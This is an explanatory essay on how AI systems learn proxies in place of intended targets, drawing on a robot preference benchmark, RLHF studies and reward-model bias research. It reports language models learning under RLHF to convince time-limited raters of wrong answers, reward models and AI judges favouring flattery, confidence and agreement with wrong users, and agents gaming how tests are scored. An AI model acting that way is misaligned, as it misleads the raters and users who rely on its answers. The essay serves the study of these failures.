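When a robot learns from what people do, a person's preference can be hard to separate from common sense. If a user keeps milk in the fridge, a robot that puts the milk there may have learned from the user or may just be doing what most people do.

Xu, Yang and colleagues built a test of this, Preference-based Planning, in *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) and updated it with newer models in 2026. It covers 290 preferences in simulated homes, offices and shops. In each of 5,000 test groups, the model gets three recordings of a user's past actions, then an incomplete instruction in a new room, such as "prepare an apple". The recordings might show that this user always washes fruit before cutting it.

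The main experiments used preferences about where things go and how to handle them, and preferences about the order of tasks. The researchers counted how many actions they would have to add, remove or replace to turn the model's plan into the right one. These are the averages for GPT-5.5, which received the recordings as written logs:

| How GPT-5.5 planned | Placement and handling (about 16 actions) | Order of tasks (about 36 actions) |
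|---|---|---|
| Directly from the recordings | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| After stating the preference it had inferred | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| After being told the right preference | 0.1 | 9.8 |

For placement and handling, nearly all the error came from failing to infer the preference. Xu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the whole benchmark, but the second column supports it less well. When GPT-5.5 had the right preference, more than three quarters of the error it made after stating its own inference remained, so planning long sequences was itself a large problem.

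All the language models did what the instruction literally asked in over 95% of cases, so a test that checked only literal compliance would have found almost nothing wrong.

Taking the recordings away shows how much the models relied on common sense. For placement and handling, GPT-5.5 named the right preference 92% of the time with the recordings and 82% without them, when it knew nothing about the user. If the recordings never turned a right answer into a wrong one, they corrected about 58% of its wrong common-sense guesses, which is much less impressive than 92%. Common sense helped far less with the order of tasks, where accuracy was 78% with the recordings and 19% without.

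The benchmark can't distinguish a preference from a habit, because its labels equate a simulated user's pattern of behaviour with that user's preference. It would label the cook who lifts pans with a towel out of habit as preferring towels.

### Offering approval without correctness

The robot that held its gripper between the camera and the object had learned to get approval without grasping anything. Similarly, a language model can sometimes get a rater's approval for a wrong answer.

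*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more correct or only more convincing. The models did programming tasks and answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for one. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an output was correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. In one version of the story task, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing would get.

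Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later tried to repeat part of this and got a different result, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

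They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step:

| Set-up | Accuracy before RLHF | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with cut stories | about 52% | about 50% |
| Llama 3.1 with full stories | 49% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 with the cuts restored | near chance | near chance |

The critique attributes the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, entirely to the missing text. Its own last experiment doesn't quite support this. When the text was cut again, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but the slight decline probably disappeared because of the new model or the step-by-step reasoning.

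Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They say they withheld the story on purpose because real raters don't have time to check long documents, and that many companies also have to cut long inputs. This fairly describes some rating work, but it makes the experiment evidence about raters who can't check the answers, and much weaker evidence about RLHF in general. The replication covered one of the settings and didn't repeat the study with people, so it doesn't show how easily a newer model would learn to convince people.

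An agent that works out how the test is scored can aim for a high score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure.

The 72% is also limited evidence, because with the full story available, answering correctly was the easiest way to get a high score. A system that optimized only for the score would also have learned to do so. A better test would take a system that has learned to answer correctly, switch it to a rater who can't check its answers, and see whether they are still correct.

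### Changing only the form of an answer

A reward model only gives scores, so it can't take a shortcut. But a tester can change how an answer looks and see whether the score changes.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more flattering, vaguer, more jargon-heavy or more like a list. Rewriting tends to change other things too, so they had the model reverse each change in a second rewrite and compared the two rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers counted how often four reward models disagreed with the majority.

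The comparison with people is essential because people sometimes do want a different form. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but their choices differed from people's in only about 13% of these cases, because people mostly preferred the lists too. On jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from people's more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The average disagreement rate across all five features was 39.4%.

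The training data may be part of the cause. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Training can turn a slight tendency like this into a strong one. Across the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

Language models used as judges had similar problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Newer models may differ. People's votes are also only signals. If most people liked an answer because it sounded knowledgeable, this test would mark a reward model correct for making the same mistake.

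In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using questions with known answers. They tested four recent reward models and one older one. For school maths problems, they compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, of about 171 and 477 words. A reward model that follows correctness should score each correct answer above the wrong one equally often. The older model favoured the long version. Several newer ones penalised it, sometimes so much that they scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

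Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was worded without doubt.

Finally, the researchers had the user suggest an answer in the question. They used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong user couldn't be put down to ignorance:

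| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the left-hand column and 100% in the right-hand column. AllenAI-Llama-8B looks almost perfect in the right-hand column, because following the user and following the truth give the same result there. DeBERTa scores almost the same whether or not the user is right.

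### Repairs that move the problem

Finding a bias of this kind doesn't make it easy to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a direct repair. They took answers that people had rejected, made them vaguer or more flattering, and trained the reward models to score these below the answers people had chosen. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but not for every feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
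|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

The reward models had liked lists about as much as people did, and flattery somewhat less. Training them to dislike both made them worse.

A repair can also push a language model towards a different bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a good reward model, with a penalty for long answers:

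reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

With λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens (pieces of words) is worth as much as 2.7 points of score. They trained the model four times for each value of λ:

| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the model's answers, so it would look like a success if length were the only measure. But the model also became more confident and less accurate, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that short answers leave less room for doubts and that reward models give higher scores to confident answers, so training raised the model's score by making it more confident. Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so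 the penalty was responsible. The extra confidence may not account for the whole drop in accuracy, because shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning.

They also re-tested a published method for removing length bias. It reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole collection of answers. But training compares a language model's answer with other answers to the same question. Within single questions, the four recent reward models all ended up penalising length on one set of everyday requests, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one, whichever direction that had taken. On maths problems, all five models ended up favouring length. Both errors largely disappear in a pooled average.

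### Changing the sender or the medium

A reward model may also respond to who seems to have written an answer. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models, relative to the others. If a reward model ignores the writer's style, its scores should not correlate with this measure.

The correlations were weak on average, at around 0.1, but reached between 0.2 and 0.4 in size for some pairs of reward model and writer. Squaring the correlations suggests that style is associated with about 1% of the variation in ranking on average, and with 4–16% in the stronger cases. Some of this association could be legitimate, because the comparison didn't hold content fixed. If one model writes better answers than another, its style will correlate with quality. A stricter test would have one model rewrite another's answers without changing their content.

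Preference-based Planning includes a change of scene. In one condition the recordings and the new task took place in the same room with the same objects, and in the other they shared only the user's preference. The table gives how often a model named the right preference about the order of tasks:

| Model and type of recording | Same room | New room |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, written logs | 87% | 78% |
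| DeepSeek-v4-pro, written logs | 86% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 68% | 52% |

Gemini's accuracy fell by about a quarter in the new room, while GPT-5.5's fell by about a tenth. The models that used video also tended to succeed on different tasks in the two conditions. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that these models had partly learned features of the room rather than the rule.

The effect of the medium is harder to judge because no model was tested with both video and logs. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 could come partly from differences between the models. The logs are also unusually clean, since the simulator names every object and action correctly.

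A system can fail this test without following the form. If a visiting child shouts "hot!" about a chilli, a robot that moves the nearest pan has followed the word, but one that does nothing may have understood that the child meant the chilli.

### Looking inside the model

Behaviour can leave two explanations open, so it is natural to look at what the model computes. Fein and colleagues did this by collecting pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as long and short answers to the same question. Inside the reward model each answer becomes a list of numbers h. The average for the long answers minus the average for the short ones gives a direction p, which they scale to length 1. They then remove whatever part of h lies along that direction:

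h′ = h − (p · h) p

If h = (3, 1) and the length direction is (1, 0), removing the component of h along that direction leaves h′ = (0, 1). The reward model then scores the answer from h′ instead of h.

This greatly reduced the biases related to length and expressions of doubt, and in three of the models it did the same for the bias related to an answer's position in a list. It hardly affected the reward models' general ability to pick better answers, as their average accuracy on a standard benchmark went from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three corrections together. The intervention is better evidence than a correlation because changing the internal quantity changed the score.

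The method didn't work for agreement with the user. Removing the agreement direction made the reward models agree less with users who were wrong, but it also made them agree less with users who were right, or caused some other loss. The researchers conclude that agreement overlaps with signals the models need. They had similar problems when they used the method to improve confidence. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the directions roughly doubled the correlation between the confidence the model favoured and whether it was right, from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because the removal took out useful information along with the bias. Removing only half as much left that model's correlation unchanged.

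So inspection can show that a score depends on a form the researchers already suspected, but it is much less able to show that the rest of the score depends on the referent. The label "length" came from the pairs they chose, and a direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones in their examples might equally separate answers people believe from answers they don't. To tell which it separates, they would need examples where people are wrong and somebody knows it, as the behavioural tests do.

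Inspection can also show that a model represents the referent without showing that the model acts on that representation. A robot may accurately estimate the pan's temperature and still act on its prediction of the shouting. To find out which it uses, a researcher has to change either the estimate or the prediction inside the robot and see whether its arm moves differently.

### Why passing covers only the range tested

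If a robot passes 300 varied tests without failing, and future evenings are like the tests, a standard statistical calculation gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. This bound doesn't apply to evenings of a different kind. If 20 features always occurred together in training, there are 190 pairs to separate and more than a million ways for some to be present and others absent.

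Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result for repairs to reward models. They compare reward models before and after a repair on a fixed set of test answers. Their theorem gives four situations in which every possible score on those answers is the same, even if the tester knows how good each answer really is. The situations differ only in which language model further training starts from. After that training, one model improves cleanly, one improves but picks up a new bias, one swaps the old bias for a new one and gets worse, and one gets worse because the repair went too far.

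A small example shows how this can happen. In an idealised form of RLHF, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before) × exp(score / k)

where k is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose k = 1, and a repaired reward model still gives a confident wrong answer 3 points more than a correct one. Training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 20. A language model that gave it once in 1,000 questions will then give it about 20 times in 1,000, which a household might never notice. One that gave it once in 10 questions will give it about 7 times in 10. The reward model is the same in both cases, so no test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers can tell them apart.

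Lamparth and colleagues prove that a tester can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring the true quality and the relevant features of the language model's outputs before and after the repair. They recommend using at least two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to establish that a repair had removed a bias without side effects. Even the full set of measurements covers only the features on the tester's list, and the proof assumes that the tester knows the true quality, which is hard to determine for many of the things people want from a language model.

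The range also includes the learner's own abilities, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the tests after an update that lets the kitchen robot control the door locks.
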